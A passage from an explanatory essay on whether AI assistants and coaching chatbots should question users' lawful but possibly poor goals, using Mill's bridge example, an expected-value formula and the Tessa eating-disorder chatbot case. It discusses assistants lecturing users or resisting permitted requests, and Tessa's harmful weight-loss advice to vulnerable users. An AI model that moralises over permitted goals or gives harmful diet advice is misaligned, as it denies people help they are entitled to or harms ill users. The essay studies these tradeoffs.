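| A fitness coach accepts Ruth's plan to lose 10 kg | Doesn't apply | Don't apply |
| A planner ranks clearing the garage above a life's ambition | Doesn't apply | Don't apply |

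Other laws fill some of the gaps. Consumer law, for instance, forbids false advertising, so a company can't claim that its coach improves sleep if it doesn't. But none of these rules covers an assistant that openly pursues a poor but lawful life goal. A coach could help Ruth spend a year chasing a promotion she doesn't want without misleading anyone.

Legislators could close that gap only by having officials judge which goals are good for people, which few people would accept. They could more easily regulate the process, for example by requiring companies to retest a coach after each major change, provide a way to report harmful advice, and tell users what the coach is designed to maximise. These duties would have addressed much of what went wrong with Tessa.

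### Should an assistant question a goal?

The law doesn't restrict most goals, so the assistant's designers have to decide whether it should question them. Critics call such questioning paternalism, meaning interference with a person's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill gave a classic reply in *On Liberty* (1859), a defence of individual freedom that most critics of paternalism would endorse. He imagines a man about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, Mill thinks the bystander should only warn him.

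Ruth doesn't know that the diet may leave her more tired, so telling her serves her own aim. Planning the diet without comment isn't neutral either, because it makes a mistaken goal easier to pursue. And people often want an assistant to speak up. Alice asked for this in advance, and one of the students who used GROW complained that the coach always agreed.

The main reason for the assistant to help Ruth as asked is that it knows little about her life. If it questions her diet, it may only be passing on a default from its training, and may be giving millions of other people the same view. A friend who questioned her diet would influence one person and would have to live with the result. Chen and colleagues' focus groups also showed that people find it tiring or insulting to justify themselves. Those who expect a lecture may stop telling the assistant the truth. Askell and colleagues take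 this argument seriously and say that failing to help is never automatically safe.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. A question is worth asking if

p·c·h − (1 − p)·d·g > k

Here p is the probability that the goal is misspecified, c is the chance that the question leads someone with a misspecified goal to drop it, and h is the harm this avoids. In the second term, d is the chance that the question leads someone with a sound goal to drop it, and g is what that person loses. The burden of being asked is k.

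Suppose p is 0.2, c is 0.5, d is 0.05, and h and g are each worth as much to the person as 60 family dinners. The expected benefit of asking is 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 dinners, and the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.4. The difference of 3.6 dinners far outweighs a minute's irritation. But if the assistant is so persuasive that one in eight people with a sound goal gives it up, d rises to 0.125 and the loss also comes to 6 dinners. With the irritation added, asking does more harm than good. An assistant should therefore question goals by informing people without pressing them to change course. OpenAI's example follows the same logic, because a standing instruction makes it more likely that the dessert is a mistake, while nothing suggests that the cupcakes are one.

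This calculation assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as harm, but the two sides may disagree once Ruth knows the facts and still prefers to be thinner. Someone who gives more weight to well-being might want the coach to keep raising the subject. For an adult whose diet isn't dangerous, the case for helping as asked is stronger, because another question would pressure Ruth without telling her anything new.

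That conclusion doesn't apply to Tessa's users. A person with an eating disorder may know all the facts about a diet and still want it because she is ill, so her informed choice is a much less reliable guide to her interests. A general assistant often can't tell from a short conversation whether it is talking to someone like this or to Ruth. NEDA and the clinicians who wrote Tessa's original replies knew whom they were serving. For a service like that, people who understand the illness should decide in advance that the chatbot will not help anyone lose weight, however clearly the user asks.
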